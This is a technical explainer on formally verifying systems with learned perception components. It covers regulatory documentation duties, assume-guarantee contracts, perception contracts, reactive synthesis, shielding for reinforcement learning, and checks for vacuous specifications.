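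Uber could have checked the assumption about its operators by reviewing recordings from the car's operator-facing camera, but it rarely did. Some months earlier, it had also reduced the crew from two people to one. That change didn't alter the software, but it affected an assumption the braking design depended on.

### What the rules require developers to document

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to describe the conditions in which a lane-keeping system operates and to show the approval authority how it stays safe when something fails. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which adopts such rules. The draft requires a description of the ODD, a safety case (a structured argument with its evidence), an audited system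 for managing safety, and reports on how the vehicles perform in use. UN vehicle regulations bind manufacturers only in countries that apply them, and the United States does not take part in the agreement behind them.

The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. Annex IV requires this documentation to include the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. Developers must also record the system's intended purpose, the origin of the data, the tests, the human oversight measures and any changes to the system planned in advance. These records cover several rows of the table, but the Act doesn't require a numerical bound for each assumption.

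This duty does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle and aviation laws. It does apply to the loan-approval network discussed earlier, because the Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The duty was originally due to take effect for such systems on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the supporting technical standards were not ready.

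ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It describes how to derive a learned component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, specify the data, build an assurance argument, and monitor the component after release. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes it binding. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard but must later review.

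In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, published in 2024, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to describe the operational domain of the whole system and derive from it an ODD for the learned component. The ODD is therefore narrower here than in the road standards, where it describes the whole driving system. For TaxiNet, the operational domain would cover airports, weather and taxiing speeds, while the ODD would also cover properties of the camera image, such as brightness. This guidance is not law, but EASA began consulting on more formal provisions in November 2025. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have also been drafting a joint standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems with learned components.

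All of these documents leave developers considerable freedom in how they express assumptions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that future assurance documents may need to record operating assumptions together with evaluation conditions, uncertainty bounds, monitoring, fallback behaviour and known limitations. A regulator comparing two cars whose ODDs both include "motorways in light rain" could then see that only one allows for a car ahead braking at 10 m/s².

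## Contracts between learned and conventional components

Developers retrain networks often, and every new version of the braking car's camera network would invalidate a proof about the car as a whole. To avoid redoing the whole proof each time, they can give each part of the car a contract (A, G), where A is an assumption about the part's surroundings and G is what the part guarantees when A holds. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) treats A and G as sets of traces. A part meets its contract if each of its traces in A is also in G.

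| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | It is daylight, and obstacles stand still in the car's path | It reports every obstacle by the time the car is 35 m away |
| Controller | The speed sensor works | It keeps the car at 20 m/s or less and starts full braking within 0.5 s of a report |
| Brakes and tyres | The road is dry | Full braking slows the car by at least 8 m/s² |

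If the three assumptions hold, the guarantees imply that the car stops in time.

### Refinement and composition

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A network that reports obstacles by the time they are 40 metres away, in daylight and at dusk, refines the contract in the table, so developers can install it without changing the rest of the proof. A network that reports them by 60 metres, but only when the sun is high, does not refine the contract because it assumes more.

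In symbols, (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) if A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁. This comparison requires each G to include every trace outside its A. Otherwise "reports by 35 metres" and "reports by 35 metres, or it is dark" would count as different guarantees, although they are equivalent for a network whose contract assumes daylight.

Two parts that work together have a joint contract:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂
A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂)

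The second line means that both assumptions have to hold whenever both components meet their guarantees. If one component's guarantee ensures the other's assumption, the environment no longer has to ensure it. For example, a controller may assume that it receives notice of an obstacle by the time the obstacle is 35 metres away. The network guarantees this, so the joint contract assumes only daylight, stationary obstacles and a working speed sensor. *Pacti* (2023) presents software that calculates joint contracts from constraints on named variables.

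### Splitting a proof in two

Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The basic assume-guarantee rule is then:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

For the braking car, let M₁ be the controller, the vehicle and the obstacle, and let M₂ be the camera and its network. P is the property that the car never touches an obstacle while moving, and A is the property that the network reports every obstacle by the time it is 35 metres away. The first premise has a short proof about speeds and distances that doesn't involve pixels. The second premise concerns only the camera and the network. After retraining the network, developers have to check the second premise again but not the first.

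A must mean the same thing in both premises. Zheng and colleagues warn that contracts are not enough if the interface between two components doesn't preserve the meaning on which the contracts depend. Suppose the network measures 35 metres from the camera, but the controller's developers meant 35 metres from the bumper, which is 1.5 metres ahead of the camera. The car can then hit the obstacle at 4.9 m/s (18 km/h), even though each team can show that its component meets its contract.

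### Circular reasoning

The rule needs a network that satisfies A whatever the controller does, but real components often depend on each other. Suppose the network reads speed limit signs correctly as long as the car drives at 20 m/s or less, because faster driving blurs the images, and the controller keeps to 20 m/s as long as the network reads the signs correctly. These two guarantees alone don't prove that the signs are always read correctly or that the car never exceeds 20 m/s, because each assumes the other. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe such mutual dependence as a known source of unsound proofs.

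Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use two small programs to show when two components can each rely on the other's guarantee. One program repeatedly copies the variable d into c, and the other copies c into d. Both variables start at 0.

- The first program guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together they do keep both variables at 0.
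- The first program also guarantees that c eventually becomes 1 if d eventually becomes 1, and the second again guarantees the reverse. But together they leave both variables at 0 forever.

The first case works because "always 0" is a safety property. Whichever program changed its variable first would break its guarantee while its assumption still held. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, so neither program breaks it at any particular moment. Two automated cars at a junction can get stuck in the same way if each is guaranteed to go only once the other has gone.

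Even for safety properties, reading a contract as "if A holds throughout, G holds throughout" is too weak. If c and d both jumped to 1 at the same step, both assumptions would be false and neither program would have violated its contract. Abadi and Lamport therefore allow a guarantee to fail only after its assumption has failed. Circular reasoning about safety is then sound by induction, because if all assumptions and guarantees have held up to step n, each guarantee must still hold at step n + 1.

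Under this stricter reading, the polite cars also violate their contracts if those contracts include deadlines. If each car must go within ten seconds unless the other has already missed its own deadline, neither may wait for the other, because both deadlines expire at the same time.

For systems with continuous motion, *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) reaches a similar result. Ordinary contracts suffice when components form a chain, but generally not when they form a loop. A car guided by a camera forms a loop because the camera's images affect how the car moves, which changes the next images.

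### Computing the weakest assumption

Engineers found the 35 metres by hand. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute such an assumption automatically. They look for the weakest one, A_w, which satisfies

M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ P if and only if M₂ ⊨ A_w

for every possible perception component M₂. A stricter assumption would reject some networks that are safe in this system, and a looser one would accept some that aren't.

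The example is TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. M₁ consists of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and the property P requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centreline and 35 degrees of straight ahead. The coarsest model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (straight, turned left and turned right). At each step, the network estimates the position and heading, and the controller steers straight, left or right.

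Păsăreanu and colleagues first confirmed that the model is safe with perfect estimates. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and ran this algorithm:

1. Compose M₁ with the negation of P, which moves to an error state as soon as P fails. Hide all events that the assumption may not mention.
2. Propagate errors backwards. If a hidden event or a change in the aircraft's actual position can lead from a state to the error state, that state becomes an error too, because no estimate can prevent the failure from there.
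3. Determinize the result, so that each sequence of visible events leads to a single state. This state stands for all the original states that the sequence could have reached. If any of them is an error, the whole state counts as one.
4. Complete the result. Wherever an event has no transition, add one to a sink state that permits everything. M₁ never produces these sequences, so there is no reason to restrict them.
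5. Remove the error state and every transition into it. The remaining sequences form the assumption.

An assumption stated only in terms of estimates is useful in practice because the aircraft has no access to its actual position. For the coarsest model, this assumption has seven states. The table, derived from the published model, groups the nine possible estimates by the command they trigger and gives the aircraft's next position and heading.

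| Actual position and heading | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | No change | Left, turned left | Right, turned right |
| Right, turned right | Forbidden | Right, straight | Forbidden |
| Right, straight | No change | Centre, turned left | Forbidden |
| Centre, turned left | Left, turned left | Forbidden | Centre, straight |
| Left, turned left | Forbidden | Forbidden | Left, straight |
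| Left, straight | No change | Forbidden | Centre, turned right |
| Centre, turned right | Right, turned right | Centre, straight | Forbidden |

When the aircraft is on the right and turned right, it has to turn left. Three of the nine estimates trigger this command: the correct one, "right, straight" and "centre, turned right". The last two are wrong, but the assumption allows them because they trigger the same command as the correct estimate.

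With 101 positions instead of three, M₁ grew from 99 states to 92,709, but the assumption grew only from 7 to 301. The computation took 82 seconds on a laptop. The assumption stays small partly because every command in the model has exactly one effect, so the starting point and the estimates so far determine where the aircraft is. Real aircraft also drift with wind and tyre grip. If the model allowed for this, step 3 would combine more states and the assumption would become stricter, and it might exclude every network.

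### Using an assumption that nobody has proved

To complete the proof, Păsăreanu and colleagues would have had to show that TaxiNet and its camera satisfy the assumption. They considered this infeasible because the network has 24 layers and nobody has a precise mathematical model of the camera and everything that affects its images. They proposed two other uses for the assumption instead.

One option is to check the assumption at run time with a monitor that stops the aircraft when the estimates violate it. PRISM confirmed that the modelled system with this monitor satisfies P. How often the monitor would intervene was estimated from the errors of two versions of the network on 11,108 images. For both versions, the probability of violating the assumption tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

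They list the error frequencies for one network in the coarsest model. When the aircraft is on the right and turned right, these frequencies imply a 26% chance that the next estimate is one of the six forbidden ones. An aircraft that starts centred and straight has about a 27% chance of a violation within five steps. A single step in this model can move the aircraft by a third of the taxiway's width, so these figures don't predict how often a real aircraft would stop. But they show that a monitor that guarantees safety can still stop the aircraft often enough to be a nuisance.

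The other use is to extract conditions on single images from a version of the assumption that also includes actual positions. For example, if an image shows the aircraft on the right and turned right, the estimate must be one of the three harmless ones. Developers can test these conditions with labelled images in any order, and Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that a network that always meets them all satisfies the assumption. Their industrial partner has used the conditions to help work out requirements for the network.

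### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption depends only on the conventional parts, so it may demand more than any network can deliver. A perception contract also takes account of how the network actually behaves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of possible estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

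- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system stays within a safe set R even if it may receive any estimate in M(x).

Together these imply that the real system stays within R, provided that it never leaves the states considered. M therefore over-approximates the network. If M(x) is very large, conformance is easy to achieve, but correctness becomes impossible.

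Suppose the braking car's network estimates distances, and the controller brakes once the estimate is 42 metres or less. If M(x) allows errors of up to 10%, the estimate is guaranteed to be 42 metres or less once the true distance is 38.2 metres. The car travels up to 2 metres between images, so it responds at 36.2 metres or more, which is enough. If M(x) allows errors of up to 20%, the car may not respond until 33 metres, and the contract fails on correctness.

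Li and colleagues learn M from samples by fitting a centre for M(x) with regression and then a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the samples. A tool then computes which states the system can reach with this M. If any lie outside R, the algorithm divides the starting states into smaller sets, discards some of the environments and learns a new contract. It stops when a contract keeps the system within R, or when a set of starting states leaves R entirely, which it reports as a counterexample.

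They applied this to simulations of an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates, both guided by cameras.

| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Ambient light, fog |
| Target for conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| New runs in the accepted conditions | 30 of 30 safe | 20 of 20 safe |
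| Conformance in those runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Runs in the discarded conditions | 8 of 10 unsafe | 19 of 20 unsafe |

The algorithm also discarded some conditions that would have been hard to guess. Ambient light was nearly normal in these conditions, but glare from the sun hid the runway's features. The aircraft's perception worked well with the sun at the same angle and much less ambient light.

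The proof applies to a landing only if every estimate conforms to the contract. In the 30 new landings, 410 of 30,000 estimates did not, an average of about 14 per landing. Unless these were concentrated in a few landings, the proof covered hardly any of the 30. The aircraft still landed safely, probably because a few bad estimates among a thousand have little effect on its path.

### Correcting perception during operation

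A running system has only estimates of its true state x, so it can't look up M(x). *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) shows how to learn a function that instead maps an estimate to a set that probably contains the true value.

The method was tested on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera. The quadcopter landed only if the set of possible positions was small enough. Otherwise, it flew to another point and measured again. It landed safely in all ten runs, while a version that acted on its first estimate failed in nine.

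*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a similar set in simulated cruise control. The method uses each estimate to infer a set of states the car might be in, picks the riskiest, and gives the controller the measurements that would be correct for that state. For example, if the car might be 20 to 30 metres behind another, the controller acts as if the distance were 20 metres.

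The 54 test scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All were safe with perfect perception, but with the networks YOLO and LaneNet, the 45 scenarios in the five kinds of bad weather were unsafe. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe (73%), and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average.

The proof that the correction works assumes that the true state is always in the inferred set. It also assumes that any action safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This is plausible for braking but doubtful for steering. A sharp right turn may keep a car at the left edge of its lane from leaving the lane, but it would take a car near the right edge out of it.

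### When a contract breaks

The main objection to perception contracts is that developers test conformance on data and don't prove it. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises early work for measuring how well an approximation of the network fitted but giving no formal bound on how often the approximation would hold.

Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that about 34,500 samples are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that true conformance is at most one percentage point below the measured value. But the inequality applies only if the contract is chosen before anyone looks at the samples, and they fitted theirs to the same samples. The bound also holds only for the distribution that produced the samples. When Sun and colleagues increased the delay of the quadcopter's camera images, the share of sets that did not contain the true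 position rose from 0.19% to 11.05%.

A broken contract also gives no estimate of the risk, because violating the contract can be harmless or dangerous. The simulated aircraft received hundreds of nonconforming estimates and landed safely every time. In the cruise control scenarios, Miao and colleagues found that conformance was broken in all 12 cases that remained unsafe after the correction. Even knowing that 90% of estimates conform isn't enough to calculate the probability of a collision without a model of how the errors follow one another.

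Vin and colleagues offer a partial answer with contracts that apply to whole runs, each with a lower bound on the probability that a run satisfies it. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, even if their failures are related.

One case study applied contracts to an emergency braking system that uses the median of the distances measured by a radar, a laser and a camera. It assumed that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if the air is clear. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate whatever the camera reports. This proof covered 35% of the situations, so all the simulation time could be spent on the other 65%. After eight hours, the lower bound on the probability that the car keeps its distance was 94.59%, compared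 with 91.55% from testing the whole car for equally long, both with 99.8% confidence.

These figures apply to a simulator in which the "camera" is the true distance plus random noise. The 94.59% also assumes that the sensor guarantees hold and that the brakes work as specified at least 99% of the time. But these assumptions are explicit, so a reader can replace any of them when better evidence arrives, which a single pass rate for the whole car doesn't allow.

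Even without probabilities, contracts let each team test its own component separately. The network's developers can check the 35-metre guarantee without a car, and the brake engineers can check the 8 m/s² guarantee without the network. After a collision, investigators can look for the first guarantee that failed while its assumption held, as long as they can reconstruct the true distances. Miao and colleagues could identify failures this way because their simulator records these distances.

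The 12 remaining failures were attributed to broken conformance, which suggests a problem with perception. But nine of the 12 occurred with one of the three controllers and none with another, on the same roads and in the same weather. Changing the controller might therefore have helped as much as collecting more data for the contract.

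## Building a system from its specification

Păsăreanu and colleagues started with an existing controller and computed what TaxiNet had to guarantee. Synthesis algorithms instead construct the controller from the specification and the environment assumptions, or report that no suitable controller exists. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, traces the problem to the logician Alonzo Church, who posed it for circuits in 1965.

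### A game against the environment

Synthesis algorithms treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. At each step the environment chooses the inputs, such as whether a pedestrian steps out, and the system then chooses the outputs, such as whether to brake. The game goes on forever, and the system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification. A strategy is a rule that picks the next output based on everything that has happened so far. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins no matter what the environment does, and this strategy is the controller.

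A specification can be consistent without being realizable. Many traces satisfy "the walk signal is on now if and only if somebody presses the button at the next step", but a controller would have to foresee button presses to produce one. Pnueli recalls that around 1981 researchers extracted programs from any specification that some trace satisfied, but those programs worked only if the environment cooperated fully.

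Here is a specification for a pedestrian crossing with a push button:

1. always (press ⇒ next eventually walk)
2. always (emergency or walk ⇒ next not walk)

The first line requires a walk signal at some step after every press. The second requires the signal to be off at the step after any step when it is on or an emergency vehicle is approaching. No controller can satisfy both lines, because an emergency vehicle might be approaching at every step. The specification becomes realizable with the assumption "always eventually not emergency", since the controller can then wait for a step when no emergency vehicle is approaching. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) give the same two formulas in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, but for requests, cancellations and grants. They simplified the formulas from a hardware specification that they found particularly difficult to analyse.

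### GR(1) specifications

For an arbitrary temporal logic formula of length n, the worst-case running time of synthesis grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has 309 digits when n = 10. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) reports that this result discouraged many practitioners from ever trying synthesis on any sizeable system.

Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar avoided the problem by restricting the formulas. Their class is called GR(1), for generalized reactivity of rank 1, and its central part has the form

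(always eventually p₁ ∧ … ∧ always eventually pₘ) ⇒ (always eventually q₁ ∧ … ∧ always eventually qₙ)

The environment has to make each p true again and again, and the system has to do the same for each q. A full specification also has conditions on the first state and rules for every step. The crossing fits this form if the engineers add a variable, "waiting", which is true from a press until the walk signal next comes on.

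| | Assumption about the environment | Guarantee by the system |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Nobody has pressed the button | The walk signal is off |
| At every step | None | After an emergency or a walk signal, the walk signal is off |
| Again and again | No emergency vehicle is approaching | Nobody is waiting, or the walk signal is on |

This form helps in two ways. Synthesis from a general formula first has to translate the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine that keeps track of which obligations are still open, and this translation causes the double exponential. In GR(1), engineers do this bookkeeping themselves, with variables like "waiting". The game that remains is also fairly simple. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) gives its solution as three nested loops:

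- The outer loop keeps a set of states from which the system may be able to win. At first this set contains every state.
- For each q, the middle loop collects the states from which the system can force its way to q without leaving the outer set for good.
- The inner loop adds states in which the system can hold out for as long as some p stays false. If the environment keeps p false forever, it breaks an assumption and the system wins.

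The outer loop then discards every state that the other two did not collect, and the process repeats until nothing changes. This takes on the order of m·n·N² operations for N states, and each operation handles a whole set of states. N still doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so 20 variables give about a million states. Bloem and colleagues used the method to synthesize a bus arbiter, the circuit that decides which part of a chip may send data next. They describe the arbiter's specification as a realistic industrial one of modest size.

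### The least restrictive assumption

When a specification is unrealizable, a tool can look for an assumption that repairs it. Chatterjee and colleagues derive the assumption from the specification alone, so no part of the system has to exist yet. The crossing shows how much the choice matters:

| Assumption | Effect |
|---|---|
| never emergency | Works, but the controller can ignore emergency vehicles |
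| always eventually not emergency | Works, but requires breaks even when nobody has pressed |
| always (press ⇒ eventually not emergency) | Not enough |
| always (press ⇒ next eventually not emergency) | Works |
| always (press ⇒ next eventually (not emergency or walk)) | Works, and requires no break once the signal has come on |

The third assumption fails because the break may come at the same step as the press. Suppose someone presses at step 0, when no emergency vehicle is near. If the signal comes on at step 1, a second person can press at that step, again with no emergency, and emergencies can then continue forever from step 2, so the second person never gets a signal. If the controller waits at step 1 instead, the endless emergencies can start then, and the first person never gets a signal.

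An assumption is usable only if the environment can satisfy it whatever the system does. Otherwise "eventually walk" would count as an assumption about the environment, even though the controller could make it false by leaving the signal off. The assumption should also be as weak as possible, but there may be no single weakest one. Suppose a lamp must either stay on until Alice arrives or stay off until Bob arrives. "Alice eventually arrives" is enough, because the controller can leave the lamp on. "Bob eventually arrives" is also enough, because the controller can leave it off. "Alice or Bob eventually arrives" is weaker than both but isn't enough, because the controller has to choose before it knows who is coming.

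Chatterjee and colleagues therefore look for small changes to the game. They first forbid every environment move after which the specification would fail even if both players cooperated. The smallest set of such moves is unique, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. They then require the environment to make certain other moves infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to. Finding the smallest set of these is NP-hard, so they settle for a set from which no move can be dropped.

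*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) warns that an added assumption may be unrealistic. One example is the earlier assumption that nobody steps out less than 35 metres ahead of a moving car.

### Winning by breaking the assumptions

A specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold" is also true when the assumptions are false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player.

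One formal example assumes that requests keep coming forever and that no request comes again before the system has granted the last one. The system must guarantee that it grants every request at the next step. A synthesized system can satisfy this specification by never granting anything. After the first request, the environment must either stop making requests, which breaks the first assumption, or make another before the first is granted, which breaks the second. An automated car could do something similar if its specification assumed that other drivers never brake hard. It could cut in sharply and force another driver to brake hard, and from then on the specification would require nothing of it.

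Researchers have proposed several repairs:

| Repair | What it requires | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading, used in GR(1) | The system keeps its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption | Doesn't cover liveness guarantees |
| Best effort | The system makes an assumption fail only where no system that meets the guarantees could have let it hold | Still permits some forced failures |
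| Assumption preservation | The system never prevents the environment from meeting its assumptions | Rules out more controllers |
| Compatibility check | The environment can meet its assumptions whatever the system does | Rejects many reasonable specifications |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | An algorithm designs both sides, and each works with any partner that meets its own specification | May find no solution even when two cooperating programs exist |

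The strict reading resembles Abadi and Lamport's rule that a guarantee may fail only after its assumption has failed. It rules out the system that never grants anything, because that system breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, before the environment has violated the assumption. If the guarantee is only that the system eventually grants each request, the strict reading no longer rules out that system, because there is no step at which the system breaks the guarantee.

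I would start with the compatibility check, even though it is strict, because it can be run on the specification before anyone builds a controller. The assumptions in the request example fail this check, and an engineer who sees that can rewrite "no request comes again before a grant" so that it no longer depends on what the system does.

A related problem is what the system does after an assumption has failed for some other reason. Bloem and colleagues imagine air traffic software that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When one too many arrives, the specification allows the software to stop serving all of them. Robust synthesis methods address this by requiring that small violations of the assumptions lead to only small violations of the guarantees. (Fallback controllers are another answer; see "Monitoring assumptions during operation".)

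### Shielding a learning agent

A synthesized controller is guaranteed to meet its specification but may not perform well. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, often performs better but offers no such guarantee. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues combine the two in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) by synthesizing a shield, a small program that blocks unsafe actions and leaves all other decisions to the agent.

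Building the shield requires a safety property and a coarse model that over-approximates the environment, but no probabilities or rewards. In one example, an agent learns to fill a hot water tank using little energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield, which needs no model of the heater, forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 more litres might flow in before the valve can close.

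A small grid shows how to compute the permitted actions. A robot can move north, south, east or west, and it stays put if it hits the outer wall. Cell A4 is a pit. Cell A3 is icy, so whatever the robot tries there, it may slide east into the pit.

1. Start with every cell except the pit.
2. Remove any cell in which every action might lead outside the remaining set. This removes A3.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. Each of the other six cells has an action that stays within the set, so the process stops here. These six cells are the winning region.
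4. In each cell, permit exactly those actions that are certain to end in the winning region.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All actions | All except east | Ice: never entered | Pit |
| B | All actions | All actions | All except north | All except north |

The shield blocks the move from A2 to A3 because, although being in A3 is not itself a violation, the shield could no longer guarantee preventing one from there. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation of the property. But the shield doesn't make the robot go anywhere, and a robot that stays in A1 forever satisfies the property.

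The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. If it replaces the action, the agent may get the reward for the safe action and learn that its unsafe choice works well, so the shield has to stay on after training. The shield also needs the robot's current cell as an input, and if a camera network supplies it, the proof depends on a perception contract.

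*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on a slippery grid with lava. The shield computed the risk of each action in each state and blocked actions whose risk exceeded a threshold of 1% or 0.1%. Shielded agents committed few violations and earned high rewards early in training. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

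### When the model omits a transition

Suppose the engineers don't know about the ice. In their model, a robot in A3 can safely turn back, so the shield lets it enter from A2 or B3. The robot may then slide into the pit even though the shield works as designed.

A harmless event can also disable the shield if the model doesn't allow it. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the system only has to be correct in environments that fit the model, so once the environment does something the model doesn't allow, the system wins automatically and every later action counts as safe. If the robot unexpectedly slips from B1 to B2, the slip itself does no harm, but a shield built this way will no longer stop the robot from walking into the pit. A practical shield should therefore raise an alarm when it observes a transition that its model lacks.

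*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that repairs its own specification. In one test, a pump in a simulated mine had to run after the water got high and stay off after methane appeared, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together, which was true in training but not in deployment.

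| Controller | Success in training | Success in deployment | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a fixed shield | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| Agent with an adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |
| Fixed controller synthesized from the repaired specification | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |

The adaptive shield detected the violation, dropped the requirement to pump when methane is present, and synthesized itself again. "Success" here means meeting the repaired guarantees, so a score of 1.00 doesn't show that the mine stayed dry. Weakening the pumping requirement was reasonable because an explosion is worse than high water, but a repair algorithm can't take that into account unless someone has specified which guarantees matter most.

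Georgescu and colleagues also required that high water always eventually clear. This requirement was unrealizable because methane might never go away, so they had to assume that two consecutive steps without methane occur again and again. This assumption has the same form as the one about breaks between emergency vehicles.

Engineers can also learn the model from data, but a transition that never appears in the data may still be possible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) handles this in one setting by assuming a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 5% and a robot tries a move 59 times without sliding, the engineers can rule out sliding with 95% confidence. If sliding is possible but has a probability below 5%, the guarantee fails.

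In tests on two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, shields based on the observed frequencies often missed the required level of safety when there was a small or moderate number of samples. Shields that allowed for the worst probabilities consistent with the data met that level but earned less reward until more data arrived, and with very few samples they could not be built. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is better evidence for these worst-case shields than the measured success rates are.

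### Training against a system-level property

A shield corrects decisions, but it can't correct a camera network that fails to report a pedestrian. Engineers can instead use the specification to improve the network. In counterexample-guided training, they use failures of the whole system to choose new training data:

1. Train the network and connect it to the controller and a simulator.
2. Search for simulated runs that violate the system-level property, here that the car never reaches an obstacle while moving. The scores from signal temporal logic guide the search towards near misses and then collisions.
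3. Find the images in those runs that the network got wrong. The simulator placed the obstacle, so it can supply the correct labels.
4. Add these images and variations of them to the training data, retrain the network and search again.

The search skips harmless mistakes, such as failing to detect a cyclist at a distance but detecting them in time to avoid a collision. If the network regularly fails to detect people in dark coats at dusk until they are 25 metres away, the search should find collisions, and the next training set will contain more examples of people in dark coats.

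The new data can cause new problems. Seshia and colleagues point out that generated data must be realistic and have a suitable overall distribution, which is harder to achieve than producing single counterexamples. A network trained on too many images of people at dusk may start to report people who aren't there, making the car brake unnecessarily. Engineers therefore need to test the retrained network on the old scenarios too.

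Training can't fix counterexamples in which somebody steps out too close for the car to stop, because even a perfect network would report the person too late. The specification is then unrealizable for this car, and the engineers have to lower its speed or add an assumption. Some failures may remain even after the search stops finding them.

### Code written together with its proof

GR(1) synthesis works with a finite number of states, which suits a traffic light better than a compiler or an operating system. To verify a compiler or an operating system, engineers write the code by hand and prove it correct in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. This has taken an enormous amount of work. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) cites the seL4 operating system kernel, which had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of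 proof for every line of code.

Given a formal specification from an engineer, language models can now write both a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. The proof assistant accepts the proof or returns an error for the model to work on. Kleppmann considers this one of the best uses of language models, because it doesn't matter if they make things up when the proof assistant rejects any invalid proof. He predicts that formal verification will become much cheaper and therefore common, and that writing the specification will become the difficult part.

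Unlike a GR(1) algorithm, a language model isn't guaranteed to find a program when one exists. If it fails, the engineer doesn't learn whether the specification is unrealizable or the model missed a valid program. If it succeeds, the proof is as good as one written by a person, but it covers only what the specification requires. For example, if the specification for a function that returns a safe following distance requires only that the result never be too short, a function that always returns 1,000 kilometres satisfies it and is very easy to prove correct.

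## Checking that a specification says what was meant

A function that always returns 1,000 kilometres as the safe following distance passes its proof because its specification is incomplete. A proof can also mislead when a property is vacuous, the assumptions contradict each other, the proof concerns a model that differs from the code, or the environment model is wrong. A verification tool reports success in all five cases, so engineers need separate checks to find these faults.

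### Vacuous properties and contradictory assumptions

Consider a property of the braking car's controller:

always (report ⇒ full braking within 0.5 s)

Suppose the network signals an obstacle by sending the value 1, but the engineer who wrote the property defined "report" as the value 2, which the network never sends. The tool then returns "yes" even if the controller isn't connected to the brakes. The property is vacuous, meaning it holds only because its premise is never true.

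To catch this, engineers ask the tool to prove something that should be false, here "always not report". If the definitions are right, the tool returns a counterexample containing a report, called a witness because it shows that the premise can come true. If the tool instead proves that there is never a report, the earlier "yes" meant only that the premise never comes true. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM wrote in 1997 that about 20% of formulas typically turned out to be trivially true in the first verification runs of a new chip design, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model.

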